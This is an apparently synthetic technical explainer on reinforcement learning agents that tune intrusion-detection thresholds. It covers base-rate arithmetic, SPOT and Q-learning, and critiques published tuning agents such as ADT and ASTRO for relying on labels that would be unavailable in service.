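# Reinforcement learning that tunes intrusion detection: when a learned threshold policy can be trusted

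## What does a tuning agent adjust, and what is it learning from?

An intrusion detection system monitors a network or a single computer and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. A signature-based system compares activity with a list of known attack patterns, so it misses attacks that aren't on the list. An anomaly-based system raises an alert when activity departs far enough from a model of normal behavior. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces the anomaly-based approach to a technical report that James P. Anderson wrote about nineteen years earlier. Anderson suggested searching audit logs for work at unusual hours or in unusual volume as a sign that someone was using another person's account.

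An operator can set a detector's threshold by hand or leave it to a statistical rule. Some researchers instead use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A tuning agent is a reinforcement learning agent whose actions change the detector's threshold or other settings, and its tuning policy is the rule it learns for choosing a setting from what it observes. How reliable such a policy is depends on what the agent observes, what it is allowed to change and what it is rewarded for.

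### From traffic to alert

*A Survey for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Yang, Acuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-stage pipeline. The system collects traffic from network devices. It turns the traffic into features, numbers such as the duration of a connection or the packets sent per second, and brings them to a common scale. A model processes the features, and the system raises an alert if the output points to an intrusion. The usual unit is the flow, a record that summarises one connection between two machines.

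In an anomaly-based detector the model's output is an anomaly score: a number for how far an observation departs from normal. Designers compute it in many ways. The detector in *Kitsune* (2018) consists of autoencoders, small neural networks that learn to reproduce their own input. After training on ordinary traffic they reproduce ordinary traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, and the size of the error serves as the score. An older and simpler score is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, give as their example:

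S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + z(k))

Here z(k) is the deviation at time step k, shifted so that it averages below zero when nothing is wrong. The sum therefore keeps returning to zero under ordinary noise but grows when a small deviation persists. For every kind of score, the system raises an alert if the score exceeds the threshold and otherwise does nothing.

A sensitivity setting changes the detector's scores, whereas changing the threshold leaves the scores as they are. In the CUSUM, an engineer chooses a constant to subtract from the raw deviation so that z(k) averages below zero. The smaller the constant, the smaller the deviations that can accumulate. The literature uses the term "sensitivity" loosely. Ghafouri and colleagues call the threshold the typical way to control a detector's sensitivity, and in everyday speech a lower threshold does make a detector more sensitive. The distinction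 matters because, as long as the scores stay fixed, an agent that moves the threshold can only choose among the trade-offs the detector already offers. An agent that changes the scores can improve or worsen those trade-offs, and a threshold that suited the old scores may not suit the new ones.

### Why most alerts can be false

Four quantities are used to assess a detector at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alert. Machine learning papers call it recall, and statisticians call it sensitivity, a term unrelated to the settings just described. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign observations that raise an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks. Prevalence is the share of all observations that are attacks, which depends on the traffic and not on the detector's settings.

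Take 1,000,000 flows, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,940 alerts, 950 are real, so precision is 8.7%. An analyst who works through them finds about ten false alarms for every attack. In general, with prevalence p, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

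precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

and when p is tiny the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Perfect detection would lift precision in the example only to 9.1%. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% in place of 1%, with detection left at 95%, would lift it to 49%.

The argument comes from Axelsson, who imagined a site with a few tens of workstations producing 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, give a prevalence of 2 in 100,000, fifty times lower than in the example above. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would then need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. If it caught only 70%, about 58% of its alerts would be real at the same false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2% at best, and Axelsson expected that a security officer would have stopped paying attention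 by then. The arithmetic holds regardless, but he acknowledged that his intrusion numbers were assumptions, and the later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, hedges a little more, allowing that the necessary false-alarm rate may be out of reach only in some cases.

Published precision figures are hard to carry over to a live network because benchmark datasets differ widely in the share of attacks they contain. According to Yang and colleagues' counts, attacks make up about 17% of the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, 57% of the NSL-KDD test set and 0.025% of version 4.2 of CMU-CERT, a synthetic set of logs about insider threats. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 95% on the first, 99% on the second and 2.3% on the third.

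Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, until everything triggers an alert and both equal 1. Raising it far enough brings both to 0. The curve between these extremes is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and any threshold rule, learned or not, has to choose a point on it.

### Setting a threshold without learning

The simplest method sets the threshold once. An engineer runs the detector on traffic believed to be benign and picks a threshold that keeps false alarms within a chosen limit. The evaluation in *Kitsune* does this with false-alarm rates of 0 and 0.001 and compares what detectors catch at each rate. If the engineer can assign penalties to false alarms and undetected attacks, a computer can instead try every candidate threshold and keep the one with the lowest total penalty. This search gives the best fixed threshold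 for those penalties and the data used. A tuning agent ought to outperform that threshold before anyone credits the learning.

Setting the threshold at a quantile of recent scores lets it follow the traffic. A detector might keep the latest 10,000 scores and set the threshold at their 99.9th percentile, so that about ten of them lie above it. This rule takes little compute and is easy to explain, but it produces roughly the same number of alerts on a quiet day as on a bad one, and a flood of attack traffic that enters the window raises the threshold. A thousand scores also provide almost no information about an event that happens once in 100,000, and Axelsson's argument implies that useful thresholds lie in that region.

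Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, attack that limit with the mathematics that engineers use to decide how high a dike must be. The operator chooses a risk q, the probability with which a normal value may exceed the threshold. Their algorithm, SPOT, takes about 1,000 initial values and sets a provisional level t at a high quantile (98% in their implementation). Under weak conditions the amounts by which values exceed a high level follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, almost regardless of how the original data are distributed. SPOT fits that curve to the excesses, which yields a scale σ and a shape ξ, and extrapolates to the threshold

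z = t + (σ/ξ) · [(q·n/N)^(−ξ) − 1]

where n is the number of values so far and N the number above t. After that it runs on the live stream. A value above z raises an alert and stays out of the model. A value between t and z joins the excesses, and SPOT refits the curve. Anything lower only adds to the count. The operator chooses only q, and SPOT works out the threshold from it, so the same q yields different thresholds on different traffic. A change to q still moves only the line and leaves the monitored values as they were.

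The threshold depends heavily on the extrapolation. With 1,000 values, 20 of them above t, a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a scale of 1, the formula puts the threshold 7.0 above t if the shape is 0.1 and 13.0 above it if the shape is 0.3. Twenty points are too few to estimate the shape precisely. In tests on synthetic noise, Siffer and colleagues found that the error in the estimate fell as observations accumulated and ended at about the same level whatever the size of the initial batch.

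SPOT was also tested on real traffic from the public MAWI archive, using the share of SYN packets (the packets that open a connection) in 50-millisecond windows. Calibrated on the end of one day's capture and run on the next day's with q at 1 in 10,000, it had a true-positive rate of 86% with under 4% false positives. The false-positive rate is far above q, partly because the test flagged every flow in a suspicious window, while q applies to the monitored quantity, which has one value per window. In the example of a million flows, a false-positive rate of 4% would mean almost 40,000 false alerts and a precision of about 2%. SPOT controls how often the score crosses the threshold, but how useful the alerts are to an analyst depends on how the score relates to attacks.

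SPOT assumes that the distribution of normal values does not change over time. DSPOT, a variant for changing streams, subtracts a moving average of the latest normal values and applies the same method to what remains. Neither algorithm needs labels or involves an agent.

Changing traffic is one reason to want a threshold that moves. Ghafouri and colleagues supply another: the damage an attack can do varies with time. They consider a water network in which an attacker falsifies pressure readings, and let the damage in each hour of a day grow with the demand for water. The defender's loss with a fixed threshold is

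loss = C · FP · T + damage from the start of the attack until detection

where C is the cost of investigating a false alarm, FP the false-positive rate and T the number of hours. A higher threshold cuts false alarms and lengthens the delay before detection. The attacker knows the threshold and starts at the worst possible hour. With C at 8, the best fixed threshold corresponds to a delay of six hours and gives a loss of 181.86. When the defender may change the threshold during the day, at a cost of 10 per change, the loss drops to 138.88, about 24% less. The schedule tolerates a delay of 23 hours through the low-demand morning and tightens to a delay of one hour around the midday peak.

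The gain shrinks as the penalty for changing the threshold grows, and once the penalty reaches 45 the best schedule is a constant threshold. The detector in the example is also crude, since the published loss implies a false alarm in about 43% of hours at the best fixed threshold. The structure of the problem still carries over to other settings. A fixed threshold has to be strict enough for the worst hours, and that strictness adds to the defender's losses during all the others.

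### Reinforcement learning in outline

Ghafouri and colleagues could compute their schedule because they assumed they knew the damage in every hour and the false-positive rate at every threshold. Few operators know either, and reinforcement learning is a way to set thresholds without a model of damage and false positives.

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For a tuning agent, the state might hold the current threshold and the number of alerts in the past hour. The actions might be to raise, lower or keep the threshold,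 and the reward might be positive for detected attacks and negative for false alarms.

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the estimate for raising the threshold when the alert queue is long is 2.0. The agent raises it, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a state whose best action has an estimate of 3.0. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, and with α at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 2.17. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally takes a random one, so that it does not settle on one action too early.

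A table of estimates becomes impossibly large when the state consists of dozens of continuous measurements. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network whose weights θ it adjusts to minimise

L(θ) = E[(r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²]

The symbol θ⁻ stands for an older copy of the weights, updated only at intervals so that the target does not shift at every step. Training samples stored past steps at random, which breaks up the correlation between consecutive steps.

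Policy-gradient methods skip the estimates and adjust the policy itself. If π(a | s; θ) is the probability of choosing a in s, and G the discounted reward collected from that step onward, the weights move in the direction

E[Σ ∇ log π(a | s; θ) · G]

so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Large steps make this unstable, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used variant, was designed to steady it. Actor-critic methods combine the two ideas: one network chooses the actions while another estimates how good they were.

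All of this assumes that the state contains what matters for the future. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. It points out that an attacker often has something the defender cannot observe, such as stolen credentials, which makes the agent's problem partially observable and harder.

Threshold tuning in the water network fits the framework. In Ghafouri and colleagues' calculation for any given cap on attack damage, the state is the hour, the longest time an attack could have been running undetected, and the previous threshold. The action is the next threshold, and the cost is false alarms plus a penalty for any change in threshold. They find the best thresholds by working backwards from the last hour. Q-learning is meant to find the same kind of answer from experience.

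### Agents that tune and agents that label

In most reinforcement learning work on intrusion detection, the agent classifies the traffic itself, so it has no separate threshold to adjust. In the standard workflow that Yang and colleagues describe, the policy takes the features of a traffic record and outputs the type of intrusion, and the reward depends on whether that output is correct.

*Q-ID* (Maliha and Atiquzzaman, 2025) is an unusually explicit example. The state is the feature vector of one flow, and the action is a label for that flow. In the paper's equations, the reward is 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other. The abstract uses +1 and −1 instead, which only shifts and rescales the reward. The discount factor is 0 by default because the dataset is fixed, so the label the agent gives one flow doesn't affect which flow comes next. Maliha and Atiquzzaman therefore call the setting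 a contextual bandit, the one-step version of a Markov decision process.

With γ at 0, the Q-network's loss reduces to (r − Q(s, a))². Training then fits the network's outputs to 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest, which is least-squares classification restricted to the label the agent tried. The restriction is artificial, because the dataset contains the correct label and so determines the reward for every label, including those the agent did not try. Maliha and Atiquzzaman also add a standard supervised loss.

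On the CICIDS2017 dataset, their system reaches 99.3% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the best competitor without reinforcement learning. Accuracy falls to 98.8% when they remove the Q-learning term, which seems to help as an extra training signal. But these margins are small, and they recommend confidence intervals without giving any. The advantage disappears in the results reported by Yang and colleagues, who list deep Q-networks on NSL-KDD with accuracies from 81.80% to 99.36%, and cite random forests at up to 99.88% and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, at up to 99.97%.

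*A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System by Integrating Siamese Network* (2026) reports a detection rate of 93.94% for previously unseen attacks, using an agent that receives +1 for each correct detection and −1 for each incorrect one. Computing this reward requires knowing which detections were correct, although the paper presents the agent as learning without labelled data. McFadden and colleagues count it as a modelling error when transitions do not depend on the state and action. Of the 66 papers they reviewed, 15 of which were on intrusion detection, they judged that 17 had modelled the problem incorrectly in this or some other way.

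We can therefore learn little about tuning agents from results on labelling agents. *Towards Learning-automation IoT Attack Detection through Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a tuning agent that adjusts a set of thresholds, one per traffic feature, for each type of device. Its actions can have consequences beyond the current record, but only if the design provides for them, because the threshold does not by itself change what traffic arrives. Suppose an agent picks a fresh threshold every minute, with no penalty for changing it, and its reward counts only that minute's hits and false alarms. It faces the same one-step problem as Q-ID, and a discount factor above zero would only make its learning noisier. The choice becomes sequential when the action moves the current threshold up or down, when changes are penalised, when uninvestigated alerts pile up, or when an attacker reacts.

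A labelling agent trained on a benchmark can be rewarded against a correct answer for every record, whereas a tuning agent that keeps learning on a live network depends on analysts to identify the real attacks. Analysts mostly investigate alerts. In the example of a million flows, they could sort the 10,940 alerts into 950 attacks and 9,990 false alarms, but the reward would leave out the 50 attacks that raised no alert.

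## What must the agent see, and will it see that in service?

Missed attacks leave a gap in the reward, and in two published tuning agents they also leave a gap in the state. The gap in the reward is easier to work around, because a designer can train the agent on an archive where every attack is labelled, then freeze the policy and never compute a reward again. But the frozen policy must still read its state at every decision in service.

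### A table of entropy thresholds

Tianbo Gu and colleagues designed the tuning agent in *Towards Learning-automation IoT Attack Detection through Reinforcement Learning* for networks of small connected devices such as smart plugs and cameras. The detector measures how evenly the packets in a time window spread over protocols, addresses or ports. The score is the Shannon entropy divided by its largest possible value:

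H = Σ p(x) · log(1/p(x)) / log N

Here p(x) is the share of packets with the value x, for example a particular protocol, and N is the number of different values. H is 1 when all values are equally common and approaches 0 when one dominates. Suppose a smart plug normally exchanges 100 packets per window over four protocols, split 40, 30, 20 and 10, which gives an H of 0.92. An attacker who adds 900 packets of the fourth protocol lowers H to 0.29.

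A threshold of 0.6 would separate the two windows, but Gu and colleagues contradict themselves about which side of it is suspicious. Their equation defines an alarm as H falling below the threshold, while their pseudocode lets traffic pass when H is below the threshold and reports the rest. When they discuss their measurements, they say that attacks raise the entropy, which does not follow from their own definition. Their code presumably tested whichever side worked, but anyone rebuilding the system has to choose a side. With the wrong choice, the detector in the example would pass the attack and report the ordinary traffic, and no change of threshold would fix this. Some attacks, such as port scans, do raise entropy, but Gu and colleagues leave those out for simplicity.

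At the start of each period, the agent reads its state, which consists of the detection rate and false-alarm rate from the previous period, each rounded to one of a limited set of values. It looks up this state in a Q-table and chooses the threshold with the highest estimated value among a fixed set of options. The detector applies this threshold to every time slot in the period, and a defender screens the alarms. The agent then receives a reward, calculated as a weighted count of hits, false alarms, misses and correct silences, and updates one entry in the table with the Q-learning rule.

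Gu and colleagues tested the design on recordings from ten devices over 16 days, with 200 ten-minute attacks at rates of 1, 10 and 100 packets per second. They report a detection rate of 98.5% but give no false-alarm rate with it, and a detector that alerts on everything would reach 100%. Across four devices, total reward over a day was on average 54.7% higher than with static thresholds. Gu and colleagues don't explain how they chose those thresholds, so the gain might be smaller against the best fixed threshold for the same day.

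The state describes how well the last threshold did, but it does not include that threshold or anything about the traffic. A detection rate of 60% with few false alarms can mean that the threshold is slightly too strict for an ordinary attack or far too strict for a slow one, and the table holds the same answer for both. Gu and colleagues expect the agent to recognise an earlier attack pattern when it returns, without learning it again. Since the table has no entry for patterns, this can work only if the returning attack produces the same pair of rates as before. In a period without attacks, the detection rate is zero divided by zero, and they do not define the state for that case. Such periods would be common, because 200 ten-minute attacks fill at most 33 of the 384 hours.

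A more basic problem is that on a live network, the procedure sends alarms to a defender, but nobody searches the remaining traffic for missed attacks. Without a count of misses, neither the detection rate nor the reward can be calculated.

### A threshold of 0 or 1

*ADT* (agent-based dynamic thresholding; Yang, Howley and Schukat, 2023) replaces the table with a deep Q-network. The detector is an autoencoder that takes in a window of ten or twelve consecutive readings. Each new reading completes a new window, which gets an anomaly score between 0 and 1.

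Before each window, the agent receives six numbers about the previous k windows (k = 2 in the main experiments): the mean and variance of the anomaly scores, and the shares of those windows that were true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. It then sets the threshold to 0, which the paper calls the active mode, or to 1, the passive mode.

Since the scores lie between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0 raises an alert on practically any window and a threshold of 1 on none. The six numbers the agent reads stop at the previous window, so ADT in effect labels each window without using that window's score. The score matters only through the mean and variance that the agent reads over the next two windows.

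ADT nonetheless performs far better than the baselines. Yang, Howley and Schukat measure performance with the F1 score, which combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR/(P + R) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On SWaT, a recording from a water treatment testbed with 51 sensors and actuators, ADT scores 0.999. The best fixed threshold scores 0.769, and DSPOT, the statistical method for changing streams, scores 0.775. On WADI, a recording from a connected water distribution testbed, ADT scores 0.998, the fixed threshold 0.345 and DSPOT 0.121. Alerting on every window would score about 0.11 on WADI.

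The three methods used different information. The fixed threshold comes from a brute-force search for the best F1, which uses the labels once. DSPOT uses no labels. ADT's state, as the paper defines it, includes fresh label information at every decision, because its shares of true positives and false negatives add up to the share of the last two windows that really were attacks.

### Copying the last two labels

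The natural baseline for such an agent is a persistence rule, which ignores the scores and copies recent labels. Yang, Howley and Schukat did not test one, but their figures allow a comparison.

The first step is to turn the percentages into counts. The SWaT file with attacks has 449,919 readings, and ADT reports that 11.98% of them are anomalous, which is about 53,900 readings. ADT's detection rate of 0.99873 leaves about 68 misses, and its precision of 0.99936 implies 34 or 35 false alarms. The same calculation for WADI, with 172,801 readings of which 5.99% are anomalous, gives about 27 misses and 13 false alarms. Both datasets have about twice as many misses as false alarms.

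Now take a rule that alerts only if both previous windows were attacks.

| Present window | Labels of the previous two | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of an attack | normal, normal | silent | miss |
| Second of the attack | normal, attack | silent | miss |
| Third to last of the attack | attack, attack | alert | hit |
| First after the attack | attack, attack | alert | false alarm |
| Second after the attack | attack, normal | silent | correct |

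The rule makes two misses and one false alarm for every unbroken stretch of attack, however long it lasts, so its error totals depend on the number of stretches rather than the number of attacks. *Learning Graph Structures with Transformer for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports 41 attacks for SWaT. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) counts 35 anomalous events in the labelled file, treating two attacks that ran back to back as one. The rule would therefore make 70 misses and 35 false alarms on SWaT.

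The agreement is closer with a more careful count. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) gives SWaT's anomaly rate as 12.14%, or about 54,620 readings. ADT treats a window of twelve readings as an attack if any one of them is, so each stretch of attack readings adds eleven windows, for a total of about 55,005 attack windows. With 70 misses and 35 false alarms, the rule has a detection rate of 0.99873 and a precision of 0.99936, which match ADT's published figures to the last digit. With the ADT paper's own anomaly rate of 11.98%, the rule's figures differ from the published ones by at most 0.00002.

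Another simple rule copies only the latest label. It makes one miss and one false alarm per stretch, so its F1 on SWaT would be 0.99936. ADT's state does not give the order of the two labels, but the agent could work it out. A correct silence together with a miss means an attack has begun, and a hit together with a false alarm means one has ended. Yang, Howley and Schukat report fifteen F1 scores on SWaT for different training settings. One is 0.99936, and six are 0.99905, the score of the rule in the table.

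All this is inferred from totals, because Yang, Howley and Schukat do not list where ADT's errors fall, and a different policy could produce the same numbers. A list would settle the question, since under the two-label rule every miss falls in the first two windows of an attack. The case is weaker for WADI. The rule fits if the file contains 13 or 14 separate attacks, which would then last 12 or 13 minutes on average. *Coupled Attention Networks for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2023) lists WADI attack durations from 1.5 to 30 minutes, so that count is plausible but unconfirmed.

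Other results in the paper also suggest this. The agent needed very little training data, 0.11% of SWaT and 0.58% of WADI, and a rule about two labels takes little data to learn. When the state covered more past windows, up to 50, the detection rate stayed high but false alarms multiplied, as expected if older labels blur the end of an attack. The F1 is lower, at 0.952, on a third dataset of measurements from Yahoo's services. Precision and detection rate are almost equal there, which means roughly one miss and one false alarm per 21 anomalous windows. This is consistent with a rule that copies the latest label on data with short anomalies.

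Yang, Howley and Schukat acknowledge that performance may suffer on datasets with isolated anomalies. A persistence rule would have this problem because an anomaly that lasts a single window is over before its label can help, and the only alert comes afterwards.

SWaT has one reading per second, so to use ADT as described, an operator would have to know for certain, within a second, whether the plant was under attack. An operator who knew that would not need the detector. A smaller concern is the data itself, since *Position* (2024), a critique of research on time-series anomaly detection, advises against using SWaT as a benchmark because it is flawed and unreliable.

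Two journal articles followed in 2024. *Agent-based dynamic thresholding for adaptive anomaly detection using reinforcement learning* (Yang, Howley and Schukat, 2024) still has the agent choose a binary threshold, but adds a method that converts it into a continuous one. It claims good results even when labels are noisy or only partly observable. *ADT* (2024) reports F1 scores from 0.995 to 0.999 on SWaT, WADI and a third industrial dataset, and claims the method also works when feedback is noisy, delayed or partial. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive reinforcement learning* (2025), repeats that claim. Both articles' abstracts describe the input as anomaly scores together with other useful information from the environment, and neither announces a new state.

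Robustness to delay would be valuable, but a benchmark with long attacks is a poor place to establish it. If the newest label is d windows old, the rule that copies it makes d misses and d false alarms per attack, and its F1 on SWaT is about

F1 = 1 − 35·d / 55,005

The score is still 0.994 with labels ten seconds old and 0.962 with labels a minute old. It stays high because most attacks in SWaT last between 2 and 25 minutes, according to *Coupled Attention Networks*, and at least one lasts far longer. If an investigation takes an hour, most attacks end before the first label arrives, and the rule raises its alerts during the normal operation that follows.

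### Which labels reach an operator, and when

Analysts mostly investigate alerts, so their feedback identifies false alarms but leaves out missed attacks unless someone finds the intrusion another way. In the earlier example of a million flows, the queue contains 950 confirmed attacks and 9,990 false alarms. The queue would look the same whether the detector missed 50 attacks, for a detection rate of 95%, missed 950, for a rate of 50%, or missed 9,050, for a rate of 9.5%.

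The false-alarm rate only moves from 1.00% to 1.01% between them, because benign flows vastly outnumber even 9,050 attacks. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), which models how analysts should rank alerts, similarly argues that a few unidentified attacks in the logs have a negligible effect because most alerts in real systems are false. An operator could therefore supply the false-alarm rate in Gu and colleagues' state quite accurately, but would have to guess the detection rate.

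Counting every flow that raised no alert as benign would be a poor repair, because the detection rate in Gu and colleagues' state would then be 100% in any period with at least one confirmed attack, however many others were missed. Every miss would also earn the agent the reward meant for benign traffic, so a threshold that let more attacks through would seem to carry little penalty.

The same repair could permanently stop ADT from raising alerts. Suppose its policy is the persistence rule and it starts in passive mode. No window raises an alert, so nobody investigates and no attack is confirmed. The record then contains only correct silences, and the agent stays passive because it needs a confirmed attack before it will alert.

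Inspecting a random sample of the silent flows gives an unbiased estimate of the misses, but it takes a lot of work. In the example, 50 of the 989,060 silent flows are attacks, about 1 in 19,800. Analysts who checked 1% of them would inspect 9,891 flows, nearly as many as the whole alert queue, and would find 0.5 attacks on average.

Active learning, in which an algorithm picks the cases for people to label, may require less labelling. *DRTA* (2025), a reinforcement learning method for finding anomalies in time series, queries labels for 1% of its samples and detects 90% of the anomalies in the Yahoo data that ADT also used. But about 1.76% of the points in that data are anomalous, roughly 350 times the share of missed attacks among the silent flows. Such algorithms also tend to query the cases whose classification is least certain, so they may never pick an attack that the detector scored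 as clearly normal. Operators can obtain known positives with less effort by injecting test attacks, but only of the kinds somebody thought to inject.

Labels that do arrive often arrive late. This is mostly an inconvenience for the reward, because the system can store the state and action and make the Q-learning correction once the analyst gives a verdict, as long as the traffic has not changed too much in the meantime. Late labels are a bigger problem for the state, because the detector needs a threshold now. The agent can read last week's confirmed rates instead of today's, but then it should also train on week-old rates. If it trains with labels one second old and runs with labels a week old, the same input will describe current traffic in training and last week's traffic in service.

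How much delay matters also depends on whether the missing labels ever arrive. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) applies a tuning agent to banking, where it acts 24 times a day. Customers are likely to dispute payments they didn't make, so much of the missed fraud is eventually reported. But an intruder who quietly uses a stolen password on a company network may never be reported.

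### States built from what the operator can observe

When a problem is partially observable, designers commonly give the agent a history of observations instead of only the latest one. A series of slightly raised scores can be informative even when no single score stands out. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems With Unknown Parameters* uses this approach for attacks that falsify data in industrial systems, feeding sliding windows of observations to a neural network.

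Another response is to compute a belief, a running probability that an attack is under way. In its simplest form, which ignores the chance that an attack starts or stops between observations, the update is

b′ = b·L / (b·L + 1 − b)

where b is the old belief and L is how many times more likely the new observation is during an attack than otherwise. With a belief of 1% and an observation ten times more likely during an attack, the new belief is 9%. A second such observation raises it to 50%. *CSLE* (2026), a platform for training security agents, includes a baseline strategy that keeps a belief of this kind and blocks network flows once it passes a threshold. The belief needs no labels in service. The values of L, however, have to come from recorded or simulated attacks, and they may be badly wrong for an attack that resembles none of them.

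A tuning agent can see much of the useful information immediately: the current threshold, the hour, the traffic volume, the distribution of recent scores, the number of alerts and the length of the queue. Because the detector scores every observation, the operator can also work out how many alerts any other threshold would have raised. Few control problems allow this kind of check on actions not taken. Investigation later shows what share of the alerts were real, and the state should include both that share and the age of the verdicts.

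The state for one decision might then contain these values. The threshold is 0.62. It raised 140 alerts in the past hour, while a threshold of 0.57 would have raised 310 and one of 0.67 would have raised 90. Of the last 200 alerts that analysts closed, 12% were real, and the typical verdict is three days old. There are 400 unopened alerts, and it is two o'clock on a Tuesday. All of these values can be collected without knowing about missed attacks. The same is true of the state that Ghafouri and colleagues used to compute their threshold schedule for a water network.

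An agent with an observable state, which leaves out the labels, can't distinguish two networks that produce the same scores and alerts when only one contains an intruder whose traffic looks normal. More training on the same inputs won't change this. The agent has to choose the same threshold for both networks, so at best it can choose well on average over the situations it met in training.

### Tuning agents since ADT

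*ASTRO* (Yar, Lail and Shah, 2026) uses a deep Q-network to set the threshold for a neural network that scores readings from SWaT and WADI. The agent's state contains only the current threshold. At each step the agent lowers the threshold by 0.01, keeps it or raises it by 0.01, and its reward is the resulting F1 score on labelled validation data. The procedure then applies the best threshold it found, 0.51 for SWaT, to every test record.

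The threshold doesn't change once training ends, although Yar and colleagues describe this as continuous adaptation. The agent searched 101 candidate thresholds, and a simple loop over all of them would find one at least as good. The search stopped one step from 0.50, the usual default for a probability score.

The detector has the advantage of needing no labels in service. ASTRO's F1 of 0.990 on SWaT comes from a test set in which half the records are attacks. Of the 7,989 normal records in that set, 80 raised false alarms, or 1%. On a separate recording of 496,800 normal readings, the same threshold produced about 20,000 false alarms, or 4%, which is about 145 an hour at one reading per second. Even if the agent had kept running, its state would not have shown the increase, because a threshold of 0.51 is the same input whether 1% or 4% of normal readings exceed it.

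*Calibrated Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time-series using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an agent that adjusts the decision boundary in response to detection performance. Even if the detector is unsupervised, measuring its performance requires labels, so the agent needs them for as long as it keeps learning.

By contrast, the agent in *DQN-IDS* (Tiwari, Bastian and Kul, 2026) labels traffic. A neural network is trained to recognise ten classes of traffic, and a deep Q-network decides whether each flow belongs to any of them. The state consists of the probability of the likeliest class, its lead over the second likeliest, and the entropy of all the class probabilities. The operator has these numbers as soon as a flow arrives, and they help to separate known from unknown traffic. The likeliest class has an average probability of 0.986 for known traffic and 0.670 for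 unknown traffic, and the paper reports an F1 of 97.8% for separating the two. Tiwari and colleagues call the method unsupervised, and neither the state nor the reward formula uses labels. But they calibrated the agent on a sample of 625 known and 625 unknown flows, and assembling that sample requires knowing which flows are which.

| Agent | What it chooses | State | Inputs that need labels in service |
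|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | An entropy threshold from a fixed list | Detection rate and false-alarm rate of the last period | Both, and the detection rate also needs the misses |
| ADT, by Yang, Howley and Schukat | A threshold of 0 or 1 | Mean and variance of the last two scores; shares of true and false positives and negatives | The four shares, including misses |
| ASTRO, by Yar and colleagues | A step of 0.01 up or down, or none | Current threshold | None, but the reward needs labels in training |
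| DQN-IDS, by Tiwari and colleagues | Whether a flow is known or unknown | Top class probability, lead over the second, entropy | None |

None of the four states includes the age of a label or the number of alerts waiting for an analyst, although any ticketing system records both.

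## How do feature scaling and feature selection change what the agent does?

Designers usually scale features before they enter a neural network, because a network that receives byte counts in the millions next to ratios between 0 and 1 tends to learn mostly from the byte counts. Yang and colleagues describe a pipeline that scales features before the detector, and a tuning agent may have a second scaler for its own state. Either scaler can change the agent's decisions even when the policy and the ordinary traffic stay the same.

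### One byte count under different scalers

Min-max scaling maps the smallest known value to 0 and the largest to 1:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

Suppose the minimum is 0 and the largest flow so far had 10,000 bytes. A 5,000-byte flow scales to 0.5. Then a 1,000,000-byte flow arrives, the scaler updates its maximum, and the next 5,000-byte flow scales to 0.005.

An unchanged policy may now choose a different setting. For example, an agent might assign a value of 2x′ to raising the threshold and a value of 0.6 to leaving it unchanged. For a flow of the same size, raising the threshold has a value of 1.0 before the large transfer and 0.01 afterwards, so the agent raises it in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second. If the detector's inputs also pass through such a scaler, the anomaly scores shift too, and the same threshold no longer divides the traffic in the same way.

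Standardisation uses the mean μ and the standard deviation σ instead of the extremes:

x′ = (x − μ) / σ

Welford's algorithm updates both one observation at a time, so the program does not have to store past traffic. *SimBa* (2024), a paper on network design for reinforcement learning, gives an equivalent form:

δ = x − μ(t−1)

μ(t) = μ(t−1) + δ/t

σ²(t) = ((t−1)/t) · (σ²(t−1) + δ²/t)

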